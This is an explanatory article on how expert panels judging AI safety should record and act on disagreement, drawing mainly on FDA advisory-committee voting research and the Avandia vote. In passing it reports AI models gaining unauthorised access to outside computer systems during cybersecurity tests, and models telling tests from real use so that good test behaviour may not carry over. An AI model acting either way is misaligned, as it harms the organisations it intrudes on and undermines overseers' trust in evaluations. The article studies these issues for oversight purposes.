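# How expert panels that judge AI safety should record and act on disagreement

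## How expert panels advise, and the ways their members can disagree

Governments and companies often ask a group of experts before deciding whether an AI system is safe enough. Suppose an agency has to decide whether a company may release a new AI model, and puts the question to a panel of eleven specialists. Seven say yes and four say no. The chair then writes to the agency that the panel judged the model safe to release.

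The letter is accurate, but an official who reads it cannot tell a seven-to-four split from a unanimous decision. The official also cannot see why the four disagreed or who they are, which matters a lot if they include the only two members who know anything about biological weapons. Suppose one of the four believes the company ran its safety tests on an earlier version of the model. A second accepts the test results but thinks they show very little. A third agrees with the majority about how dangerous the model is, but considers that too dangerous to release. The fourth would have accepted a release through the company's own servers, but thought the panel was also being asked about publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter a copy. A phone call to the company might settle which version it tested, but it would not resolve the third member's objection.

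The seven yes votes are also less clear than they look. Some members may have meant "yes, provided the company keeps monitoring the model". If the members voted aloud in turn, some may have followed earlier speakers against their own assessment, which is known as herding.

A panel is a group of experts who give a collective judgement to a decision-maker, the regulator, agency or company that then decides. US agencies call one kind of panel an "advisory committee". An override is a decision that goes against the panel's majority advice. If the agency in the example blocked the model, it would override its panel, even though four members would agree with the decision. The bodies that now judge AI safety include government testing institutes, international scientific panels, company ethics and safety boards, and independent evaluation organisations.

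An override does not necessarily mean that something went wrong. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), committee votes are advice and the agency's leaders decide, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains. The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) likewise treats scientific advice as one of several factors in a policy decision. Under the UK Food Standards Agency's *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees*, panels mainly assess risks and leave decisions about managing them to others. The agency must tell a panel what it did or did not do with the advice, and why. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision-maker doubted the panel's science or accepted it but gave more weight to something else.

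### Three forms of advice

Panels report in three main forms. Some publish a vote count, which shows how many members took each side but not why. Others publish a consensus report, a single text that all or nearly all members accept, with no vote count. It gives the reasoning members share but leaves out how much they disagree. Panels can also publish a majority text together with minority opinions, which are written statements by members who disagree with the panel's conclusion. This records the reasons on both sides, but not the doubts of anyone who reluctantly signed the majority text.

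Members tend to like voting. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former FDA committee members in 2024, and 87% gave voting the top mark for importance. This does not establish that the FDA learns more from a vote than from the discussion before it. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, thought that votes can be useful without being necessary at every meeting.

The British *Code of Practice* makes agreement the objective but warns committees not to ignore real differences for the sake of unanimity. Where members cannot agree, the record should contain the majority and minority positions, the reasons for the difference and the remaining uncertainties. It need not say who held which position unless those members ask to be named. Britain's Food Standards Agency, however, wants a minority report to name the members who dissent. Anonymity protects a member who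 may later need work or data from the company under review, but a name lets the decision-maker check whether the dissenter is the only panel member who knows the relevant field. AI panels may have only one or two members with expertise in a particular danger, so leaving out the dissenter's field could deprive the decision-maker of important information.

Under the same UK code, members should support the panel's position, or its majority and minority positions, once the panel has settled them, and should not undermine the panel's authority. The written record is therefore the main outlet for dissent, so its accuracy matters more than it would if members could campaign against the panel's position.

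### Four kinds of disagreement

A vote count records all four dissenters in the example as "no", even though they disagree with the majority about different things: the facts, the strength of the evidence, how much risk is acceptable, and the question itself.

Disagreements about facts are the easiest to deal with, at least when someone can check the facts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the AI company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a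 fourth incident among them. A panel that met at the start of August would have worked from the wrong number, however long it deliberated. It would have needed another search of the logs, and if the count mattered to the verdict, the sensible course would have been to postpone the vote.

Members can also agree on every test result and still disagree about what the results support. Suppose a model behaved well in all its safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour under test may not carry over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that this awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. One member may find the test results strongly reassuring and another only weakly reassuring, without either having misread them. The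 panel should ask both members what further result would change their minds and, if there is time, run a test that could produce it. If there is not, the panel can record how confident each member is.

Public disagreements about the gravest risks from AI seem to be mostly about causes and forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for where they contradicted each other. On existential risk, causal claims accounted for about 40% of the underlying contradictions, forecasts for about 26%, facts for 19% and values for 11%. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction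 as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that research and new evidence can narrow disputes about causes and forecasts, while disputes about values and definitions call for negotiation or translation. The percentages may not apply to panels, because podcast guests do not have to approve or block anything. A panel that does may start arguing about values much sooner.

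Panel members can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Two members might both put the chance that a model contributes to a disaster at one in a thousand per year, yet vote in opposite directions. Further testing could change the estimate, but it could not settle whether one in a thousand is low enough. There is no agreed figure. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements about such limits to 166 experts and found areas of both agreement and divergence. It remained unclear in the field which limits would be appropriate or how to set them. Some developers look only at marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what existing models already pose. By that standard, a dangerous model could pass because a competitor had already released one that was just as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's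 decision to accept a risk before release.

When members disagree about how much danger is acceptable, the panel should report its estimate of the danger and the level each side would accept, then leave the choice to the decision-maker, who is accountable for it. Technical expertise gives a member no special authority over how much danger other people should bear. The *Code of Practice* supports this division. When a committee offers a range of options, it should separate different interpretations of the evidence from uncertainty in the evidence, and separate both from social, ethical or economic considerations.

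A panel could instead average its members' ratings, but this can hide disagreement about what makes a response good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages, using shared instructions. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rating scales, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. It was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. The raters also differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different views of good care: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. If one rater gives a reply 5 because it keeps a suicidal person talking, and another gives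 it 1 because it fails to direct that person to emergency help, the average of 3 represents neither judgement.

Three raters can show that such a division exists, but not how common each outlook is. They also judged single replies without a patient's history, and some of their disagreement might disappear if they had one. But a larger panel would not necessarily agree more. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) describes a later poll in which more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting also split almost evenly.

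Finally, members may be answering different questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Panel members who all shared METR's view could still split on a ballot that reads "Do you agree with the developer's assessment?" Those thinking of the overall risk would vote yes, and those thinking of the threshold might vote no.

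This is probably common. When Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI's effect on human relationships, only about a quarter of the pairs contradicted each other. The remedy is to rewrite the question, preferably before anyone votes. The Food Standards Agency must define the issue clearly for its panel, and the panel's chair sends the task back if discussion shows that it needs more work.

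Disputes often mix these kinds of disagreement, and members do not always say which kind they are having. In the podcast study, speakers left unstated about 43% of their value premises and 40% of their definitions, but only 9% of their factual claims. A chair who waits for members to state their values and definitions will therefore hear much more about the data than about what each member means by "safe".

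### Why AI safety is hard to judge by panel

All of this also applies to panels on medicines or bridges, but AI adds further difficulties. The first is that the tests are new and do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about the same on standard tests. Engineers in older safety-critical industries can often show that a system meets a numerical reliability target, but nobody can yet do this for the harmful behaviours of a general-purpose AI model.

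Developers also hold much of the evidence. The four break-ins came to light because Anthropic searched its own records. Outside reviewers depend on what a company shows them and what it lets them publish. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but redacted nothing. When all panel members have read the same selection of material, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears, because an omission would mislead them all in the same direction.

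The worst outcomes are hard to test for because they are rare, yet severe enough to matter even at very low rates. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above about one in a thousand, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million. Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious. An outside reviewer who read ten thousand of those transcripts at random would almost certainly have seen none of the four.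 Panel members must therefore rely on judgement for the outcomes that worry them most, and their judgements can differ widely because there are no test results to correct them.

The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to Bengio and colleagues. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were also getting harder to measure. A panel that takes four months to gather evidence, deliberate and write may deliver a sound verdict on a model that the company has already replaced. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because people may be using the model in the meantime. The Food Standards Agency asks its panels to say whether the evidence is changing or static, and how new developments might affect their conclusions. An AI panel could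 do the same by naming the exact version it judged and the changes that would require it to meet again.

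## The FDA's change from voting in turn to voting at once

When panel members vote aloud one after another, most of the votes in an eleven-to-nothing result may come from members following the first two or three who spoke. The best real-world evidence on this comes from the FDA's advisory committees. In 2007 the agency began moving them from sequential voting to simultaneous voting, in which members learn each other's votes only after everyone has voted. The agency publishes verbatim transcripts, so researchers can compare meetings before and after the change.

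The FDA convenes a committee when a decision about a drug or medical device is unusually difficult. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a standard drug committee of eleven members who serve for four years, joined by extra specialists for particular meetings. One member represents consumers. A representative of the drug industry also takes part but cannot vote. Members receive briefing documents from both the company and the agency beforehand. The meeting usually lasts a day. The company and FDA staff present the evidence, committee members question them, and members of the public speak. The committee then discusses a list of questions from the FDA and votes on some of them, with each voting member choosing yes, no or abstain.

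Under the old procedure, members voted one at a time, in an order set by the seating plan. Each gave their name and vote, and a reason if they wished. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the member called on first at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, who admitted to "hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question".

Members now finish their discussion, vote at the same moment, and only then state their votes for the record and explain them. At first they voted by raising their hands, and later by pressing electronic buttons. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gave two main reasons for the change. Early votes might sway later voters, perhaps without their noticing, and remarks made during the voting might change how later voters understood the question. The agency rejected secret ballots because it wanted the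 public to know which expert held which opinion. In *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), Urfalino and Costa coined the term "secret-public voting" for this procedure because the votes are secret while members cast them and public immediately afterwards.

### Why the third voter may ignore their own reading

A small calculation shows that herding can happen even when no member is timid and all are honest, careful and trying to get the answer right.

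Suppose eleven members must judge whether a product is safe. Before they look at the evidence, it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each member studies the evidence alone and arrives at a private reading, which is right 70% of the time. The members' errors are independent, and all the members know they are equally reliable.

The first member votes according to their own reading. If the second member's reading agrees, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the two readings cancel out, and we can assume the second member sticks with their own. So the first two votes reveal the first two readings.

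Now suppose that both voted "safe" and the third member's reading is "unsafe". That member has three equally good readings to go on, two for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The odds that the product is safe are

(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3,

which is a probability of 70%. The third member therefore votes "safe", against their own reading. They would have voted "safe" with a "safe" reading too, so their vote tells the fourth member nothing. The fourth member is then in exactly the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them. The panel votes eleven to nothing even if the last nine members all privately read the evidence as "unsafe".

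If the first two members disagree, their votes cancel and the third member starts afresh, as though voting first. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. The majority ends up wrong if the first pair to agree is wrong, or if all five pairs split and the eleventh member is wrong:

0.09 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³ + 0.42⁴) + 0.42⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.157.

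In a simultaneous vote, the majority is wrong only when at least six of the eleven readings are wrong. By the binomial formula, the probability of this is about 7.8%. Voting in turn therefore roughly doubles the risk of a wrong majority, to about 16%, although the members and their evidence are the same.

The calculation also shows that an eleven-to-nothing sequential vote may reflect only two members' own readings of the evidence. Members voting in turn are unanimous whenever the first two agree, which happens 58% of the time, and about 16% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. Members voting at once are unanimous only 2% of the time, but only about one in 11,000 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong.

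These numbers depend on the assumptions. If a torn second member tosses a coin instead of trusting their own reading, the sequential error rate rises to about 25%. Real members differ in reliability, hold views weakly or strongly, and make some of the same mistakes because they read the same briefing documents. Above all, the members in the example never talk to each other. In a real meeting, someone with a contrary reading could explain it before the vote, and the others could judge their reasons. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) modelled how FDA committees learned and voted between 2007 and 2020, and estimated that deliberation significantly improved their accuracy.

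The example poorly predicts the effect of the FDA's change. Unanimous votes fell from roughly 45% to 26% of the total, a much smaller drop than the one the example implies, from 58% to 2%.

### How many votes were herd votes

Counting unanimous votes cannot measure herding, because members also agree when the evidence is clear. Transcripts occasionally show a member being influenced by earlier votes or comments. When a committee voted in 2003 on a side effect of the lung drug Ariflo, one member thought the question called for a "no" with caveats but voted "yes", in part "to go along with what I have heard here so far". At another vote on the same drug, a member asked to pass and listen to the others first. The chair agreed but said that not everybody could pass. Urfalino and Costa found few such moments, but transcripts would not show members silently changing their minds.

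Newham and Midjord tried to estimate the hidden cases. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs, from 1996 to 2014, of which committees had decided 375 sequentially and 438 simultaneously. In their model each member receives a private signal *s*, a number that tends to be higher when the right answer is yes. Seeing *s* multiplies the odds of "yes" by

[1 + τ(2*s* − 1)] / [1 − τ(2*s* − 1)],

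where τ measures how informative the signals are. Members vote yes if the resulting probability exceeds their personal standard of proof, π. Some members use only their own signal. Others, whom the model calls herd types, also take account of the votes they have heard. A herd vote occurs when a herd type votes differently from how they would have voted without hearing anyone.

The average estimates were τ = 1.26 and π = 0.58. With those values, and a question that starts out evenly balanced, a member needs a signal above about 0.56 to vote yes. If the earlier votes raise the probability of "yes" to 80%, a herd type needs only about 0.31. Only herd types whose signals fall between 0.31 and 0.56 therefore change their votes. Someone with a signal of 0.7 would have voted yes anyway, and someone with a signal of 0.2 still votes no.

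This explains why few members follow others even when many are willing to. Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of panelists were herd types, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, or roughly one vote per question on an eleven-member committee.

The model uses the order of the votes to separate herding from ordinary agreement. If eight members vote yes and three vote no without following one another, the three "no" votes could fall anywhere in the voting order. Herding makes some orders more likely than others, because an early run of votes influences the members who vote next. The model uses the simultaneous votes as a baseline for how much members agree when they cannot follow each other, and it estimates how cautious each member is from their votes on several questions. It then uses those estimates and the order of the older votes to estimate how many members were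 herd types.

Temporary members of the FDA's panels were more likely to be herd types than regular members were (55% against 38%). This matters for AI panels that bring in specialists for a single meeting, because the specialist may be the only member who understands the danger under discussion.

Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting makes better use of what members know. They add in their poster that herds can form in either direction and that the difference comes from rare herds toward the wrong decision. They base this conclusion on calculations within their model, not on which drugs later proved safe. The model also leaves out discussion. They use votes cast after 2007 to help estimate how members would have voted before 2007 without hearing each other's votes. If the new procedure also changed what members said to each other before voting, some of what looks like herding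 may be due to that change instead.

### What the new procedure did to the discussion

Some evidence suggests that the discussions did change. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study by Chan and Markou in *Management Science*, covers 1,091 voting questions from 563 committee meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016. Nearly 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote before the switch to simultaneous voting, and about 26% did afterward. When Chan and Markou adjusted for differences in the products, committees and questions, the estimated drop was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

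Their explanation is that voting at once changes the discussion before the vote. A member who expects to hear the others' votes can stay quiet during the discussion, because those votes will reveal what colleagues think. Members who vote at once have to find out beforehand by asking. Their questions bring out considerations that only one or two members knew about, and when members understand a hard problem more fully, they are less likely to all vote the same way.

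To test this, Chan and Markou measured how varied each discussion was using Word2Vec, a program that gives each word a position in a space of 100 dimensions so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Each transcript becomes a cloud of points, which is larger when the discussion covers more varied subjects. They measured the cloud's size by the logarithm of its generalised variance, which is the determinant of the matrix that records how the points spread and vary together. After the change, the variance per dimension grew by about 3.3% on average. The spread shrank slightly along the five directions where it was largest and grew along 93 of the other 95, so the extra variety seems to have come from lesser topics.

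After the switch to simultaneous voting, the share of members' questions that named another voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more even. Both changes are modest, but the theory predicts them and simple vote-following does not.

Chan and Markou then estimated how much of the fall in unanimity was due to wider discussions. They multiplied the estimated effect of the new procedure on the variety of discussion by the estimated effect of that variety on unanimity. On the log-odds scale of their model, wider discussion accounted for 0.273 of the fall, or 52.5%, and everything else, including herding, accounted for 0.247.

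This is weaker evidence against herding than it may seem. The remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its standard error was 0.230, so the data are also consistent with an effect larger than the whole estimated fall. The word clouds measure the range of what people said, so a long digression would enlarge a cloud as well as a useful objection would. Messy evidence about a drug can also produce both a wide discussion and a split vote. If the FDA sent its committees harder cases after 2007, that could explain part of the apparent effect of discussion. Chan and Markou controlled for several signs of difficulty, such as whether the product was new and whether the FDA had given it a special designation, but no set of controls captures how close a decision is.

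Even so, their result suggests that a panel may get little of the benefit if it adds a simultaneous ballot at the end of a meeting without telling members in advance. FDA panel members knew the procedure from the start, so they had a reason to question each other before voting.

### Later withdrawals and boxed warnings

To see whether more disagreement led to better advice, Chan and Markou followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as mistaken if the drug later left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems, or if the FDA gave it a new or stronger boxed warning, the most serious warning a US drug label can carry.

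| Outcome | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drug later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug already had a boxed warning at approval | 27 of 70 (38.6%) | 77 of 145 (53.1%) |
| Drug approved without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug approved with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

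Withdrawals, first boxed warnings and strengthened warnings all became less common after the change. But recently approved drugs have had less time for problems to emerge, so Chan and Markou also compared the rates at which problems appeared over time. Only the result for first boxed warnings remained statistically significant. The estimate for withdrawals still suggested a decrease, but the sample included only eleven withdrawals. The estimate for strengthened warnings suggested an increase, with a very wide margin of error.

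After adjustment, the rate of first boxed warnings was about 94% lower under simultaneous voting, a drop so large that it is hard to attribute to a change in how people vote. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after, a difference well within chance, so they did not become much stricter or more lenient. If the new procedure made drugs safer, it probably did so by giving FDA staff better information for writing the label.

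The rise in boxed warnings at approval fits that account, but it fits equally well if the FDA had become more careful about labels for other reasons. Merck withdrew its drug Vioxx from the market in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of missing the drug's dangers. That pressure might well have led the agency to put warnings on labels earlier, leaving fewer to add later, whatever its committees did.

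Some of the counted "errors" may also have been unavoidable. A rare side effect may appear only after far more people have taken a drug than took part in its trials, and the panel could not have discovered it through discussion.

The data don't capture the opposite mistake, voting against a good drug. The FDA usually does not approve a drug after a committee votes against it, so nobody finds out how it would have performed. The steady share of recommendations makes it less likely that committees simply became more cautious, but it doesn't show whether they turned down the right drugs. If a panel kept an AI model from release, its record would also lack evidence of how the model would have performed.

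### Whether the voting change was the cause

All of this evidence compares one period with another. Chan and Markou treat every committee as having changed on 1 August 2007, so they have no comparison group that kept the old procedure. Other things also changed around that time. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* reported on draft guidance, issued the same year, about members' conflicts of interest and their public disclosure. The following summer, the FDA's *Draft Guidance for the Public and the Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2008) covered when the agency should consult a committee. A change in which drugs reach a committee could alter the discussions, the votes and the later safety record.

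Chan and Markou checked several of these possibilities. Their main results held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, when they compared meetings under the same chair, and when they kept only committees in which most members had served both before and after the change. New membership is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a change in the difficulty of the cases is harder to rule out.

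Evidence from medical device panels raises a further doubt. In *Blind Voting and PMA Advisory Panels*, Gibbs and Gibbs (2018) date these panels' switch to blind simultaneous voting to 2010. They compared 37 votes before the switch with 52 after it and found that the votes did not become more divided. This test is also imperfect, since the FDA began asking for separate votes on safety, effectiveness and the balance of benefit and risk at the same time, and better applications may have reached the panels. If device panels were still voting in turn between 2007 and 2010, Chan and Markou wrongly counted those meetings as simultaneous votes, which would probably make their estimates too small. Device panels could also have provided the comparison group they lacked for those three years.

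The starting date is not clear-cut for drug committees either. Chan and Markou confirmed the August date from transcripts, but Citeline's trade-press report *On Your Mark, Get Set, Vote!* described a heart-drug committee's meeting on 11 December as a trial run of the new procedure.

The reform also stopped members from voting in sequence and from voting aloud. Urfalino and Costa think ending spoken votes mattered more than the FDA realised. A member who votes aloud can say "yes, but only for children", and the chair will usually count it as a yes. In February 2005 a joint committee voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting Vioxx back on the market. By Urfalino and Costa's count, four of the 17 had approved something narrower than the question proposed, such as a lower dose. Without them there were 13 in favour and 15 against. Silent voting prevents members from attaching conditions as they vote,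 but it doesn't fix a badly worded question.

Some of those half-hearted votes seem to have become abstentions, which rose from 0.5% of votes before the reform to 4.1% after it in the six drug committees they studied. Unanimous results fell from 45% to 36%, while results with a majority of at least 75% but short of unanimity rose from 24% to 35%, so their combined share hardly changed. The sample included only 38 questions before the reform and 83 after, so the fall in unanimity could be due to chance. If the fall is real, the typical effect was to turn a vote of 11 to 0 into something like 10 to 1. That would rarely change the verdict, but the agency would learn that somebody had a doubt.

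Panels can adopt simultaneous voting without settling these questions. It takes no longer than voting in turn, it removes one known reason a vote can be misleading, and nothing in the FDA's record suggests that it made the advice worse. But the 2008 guidance only recommends it, and the Federation of American Scientists wants revised guidance to explicitly eliminate sequential voting.

### Members who speak late

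A simultaneous ballot stops members from following each other's votes, but they still hear each other speak. Broniatowski and Magee, in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied one FDA panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005, using only votes in which somebody disagreed with the majority. Members whose seats caused them to speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, both in meetings with sequential votes and in some that already used simultaneous ones. In the sequential votes, members who voted later were also more often in the minority, but that link was weaker.

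Simple herding predicts the reverse. In the eleven-member example, everyone joins a run of matching votes once it has begun, so any dissenters must have voted before it started. This holds even when unanimous votes are left out. The observed pattern also appears when members vote at once, so herding on votes cannot explain it.

The order of speaking may instead matter because of persuasion. A member who raises a doubt early can persuade colleagues and end up in the majority, but if someone raises the same doubt an hour later, most of the panel may have already decided. If so, late speakers are no more contrary than other members but have less chance to change the result.

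Other explanations are possible. The seating may not have been random, and people who disagree may speak differently from people who agree. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words members spoke at 49 device meetings between 2011 and 2016 and found that those who talked more were more likely to dissent or abstain. They probably talked more because they had objections to explain.

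In the drug committees, by contrast, Newham and Midjord found that under sequential voting, members in later seats were if anything slightly more likely to match the vote just before theirs. The effect was less than half a percentage point per seat and only marginally significant. This result fits herding a little better, but it does not overturn the finding about the device panel because it concerns different committees and a different measure.

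Broniatowski doubted that panels could remove this kind of influence. "Someone has to speak first," he told MIT News in *New paper examines how seating of FDA advisory committee members might impact their votes*. RAPS (2013), a regulatory affairs organisation, suggested that the FDA try a random speaking order. This would at least spread the advantage of speaking early. Over enough meetings, the FDA could also learn whether speaking order changes votes, because chance would decide who spoke last. For an AI panel with a single expert on biological weapons, a random order may be too risky. The chair could instead have that member present the evidence early and withhold their verdict until everyone votes.

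## The rosiglitazone ballot: how the wording of a question shapes a vote

Even if every member votes independently, the result depends on the voting question, meaning the exact wording and answer options the panel receives. In July 2010 the FDA asked 33 experts what it should do about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. Press reports gave different impressions of the vote, although their arithmetic was correct.

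The FDA approved rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, in 1999. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and colleagues pooled earlier trials and found a 43% higher risk of heart attack than with a placebo or other diabetes drugs, according to Scientific American's *Diabetes drug investigation yields unclear decision from FDA committee*. That year an FDA panel voted 20 to 3 that Avandia increased cardiovascular risk and then 22 to 1 that its benefits outweighed its risks, Good Morning America later reported. The FDA kept the drug on sale with a stronger warning and called a second panel when new data arrived.

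The second panel had five options, from withdrawing the drug to weakening its warnings (Pink Sheet, *Avandia Committee Review*). The Los Angeles Times (2010), in *FDA panel says Avandia should stay, but with restrictions*, reported 12 votes for withdrawal, 10 for restrictions on its use, 7 for stronger warnings alone and 3 for no change, with 1 abstention. That accounts for all 33 members, so nobody voted to weaken the warnings.

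### Several majorities from the same ballots

The Los Angeles Times based its headline on the 20 votes for options other than withdrawal (10 + 7 + 3). GlaxoSmithKline did the same when it announced that the panel had "voted to allow Avandia to remain on the market". In the New York Times, *F.D.A. Panel Votes to Restrict Avandia* (Harris, 2010) reported that the panel wanted the drug either withdrawn or severely restricted. Those two options also had a majority, with 22 votes (12 + 10). Scientific American pointed out that withdrawal had received more votes than any other single option. BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010) combined the two mildest choices, which gave three almost equal groups of 10, 10 and 12.

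If the FDA had asked a yes-or-no question instead, its wording could have decided which of these results became official. The table shows the results if members had answered in line with their actual ballots, leaving out the abstention.

| Yes-or-no question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should Avandia stay on sale? | 20 | 12 |
| Should the FDA either withdraw Avandia or restrict its use? | 22 | 10 |
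| Should the FDA do more than it does now? | 29 | 3 |

A better way to read the ballots is to compare the options two at a time. The options run from mild to severe, so we can reasonably assume that a member who lost their first choice would want the nearest remaining one. On that assumption, restriction beats withdrawal by 20 to 12, because everyone who wanted something milder would side with it. It beats stronger warnings alone by 22 to 10, and no change by 22 to 10 even if all seven members who wanted only stronger warnings preferred no change to restriction. Restriction was the first choice of fewer than a third of the panel, but it would have won a head-to-head vote against any other option.

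### What the FDA decided, and what it decided later

The FDA chose restriction too. In *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone*, the agency's leaders Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg (2010) explained why. A label change alone would not be enough, because doctors do not always read new warnings. The case against withdrawing the drug was that some patients might have no good alternative and that the evidence of harm was "concerning" but "not definitive". New patients could have rosiglitazone only if other medicines failed to control their blood sugar and they decided for medical reasons against pioglitazone, a similar drug. The European Medicines Agency suspended rosiglitazone's authorisation in the same month (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012, *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*).

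The ten members who voted for restriction may not have expected restrictions as tight as those the FDA imposed. Healio's *FDA panel* (2010) gave patient and provider education as examples of what the option covered. But under the FDA's programme, the number of prescribers fell from almost 109,000 to about 2,700, according to company figures in The Hospitalist's *FDA*. Any member who had only wanted doctors to be better informed got a result much closer to withdrawal.

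On another question, the FDA went against the panel. Members had voted 20 to 10 that, if rosiglitazone stayed on sale, a trial comparing it directly with pioglitazone should continue. It did stay on sale, but the FDA stopped the trial. Researchers would have had to tell participants that rosiglitazone might be worse for their hearts and that they were unlikely to receive it outside the study. The agency did not think the trial's likely benefit to public health justified asking people to take part on those terms.

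The FDA also ordered an independent re-examination of an older trial called RECORD, in which doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. In November 2013 the agency concluded that rosiglitazone did not show a higher risk of heart attack than the standard drugs metformin and sulfonylurea, and lifted most of the restrictions (AJMC, *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions, but Most Find Action Moot*, 2013). The FDA (2015) later ended the rest of the programme. Nissen remained critical of the agency in *Rosiglitazone* (2013), and several members of a 2013 panel noted that RECORD's open design was still a limitation.

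The FDA asked the 2010 panel about rosiglitazone's heart risk twice, each time with a different comparison. Members voted 18 to 6 that the data suggested a higher risk than with other types of diabetes drugs, and 21 to 3 that they suggested a higher risk than with pioglitazone. Each time, nine members considered the data insufficient. RECORD had compared rosiglitazone with metformin and sulfonylurea, so its re-examination counts against the first finding but is little evidence about the second. If the FDA had asked only "Does rosiglitazone increase the risk of heart attack?", nobody could now tell which members the new evidence contradicted.

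### How wording changes the answer

A yes-or-no vote hides which members think nobody knows the answer. The panel also voted on whether the data suggested more deaths with rosiglitazone than with pioglitazone. Seven members said yes, 12 said no and 14 called the data insufficient. Without the third option, those 14 would probably have voted no, since insufficient data do not suggest anything, and the official result would have been 26 to 7 against a link with deaths. If the FDA had instead asked whether the data ruled out extra deaths, the same 14 would probably have voted no again, along with the seven who thought the drug more dangerous. The vote would then have been at least 21 to 12 against the drug, although no member's opinion had changed.

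Even when a ballot lets members choose "undecided", later reports of the vote can leave those members out. Woodcock and colleagues reported the votes on heart risk as 18 to 6 and 21 to 3 without mentioning the nine undecided members. Eighteen is 75% of the members who took a side but only 55% of the panel.

The example of deaths also shows that a question can place the burden of proof on either side. In 2010 the panel member Lamont Weide did not want to take the drug from patients who needed it "without definitive evidence", so the critics had to prove harm. FDA reviewers who wanted it off the market placed the burden on the other side, writing that the agency had never identified the unique health benefits that justified keeping it on sale. Two people with identical estimates of the risk could vote differently for this reason alone. An AI panel would face the same problem if it could be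 asked either whether a developer had shown its model to be safe or whether anyone had shown it to be dangerous. A panel with little evidence could honestly answer no to both, but the decision-maker would block the model after the first answer and release it after the second.

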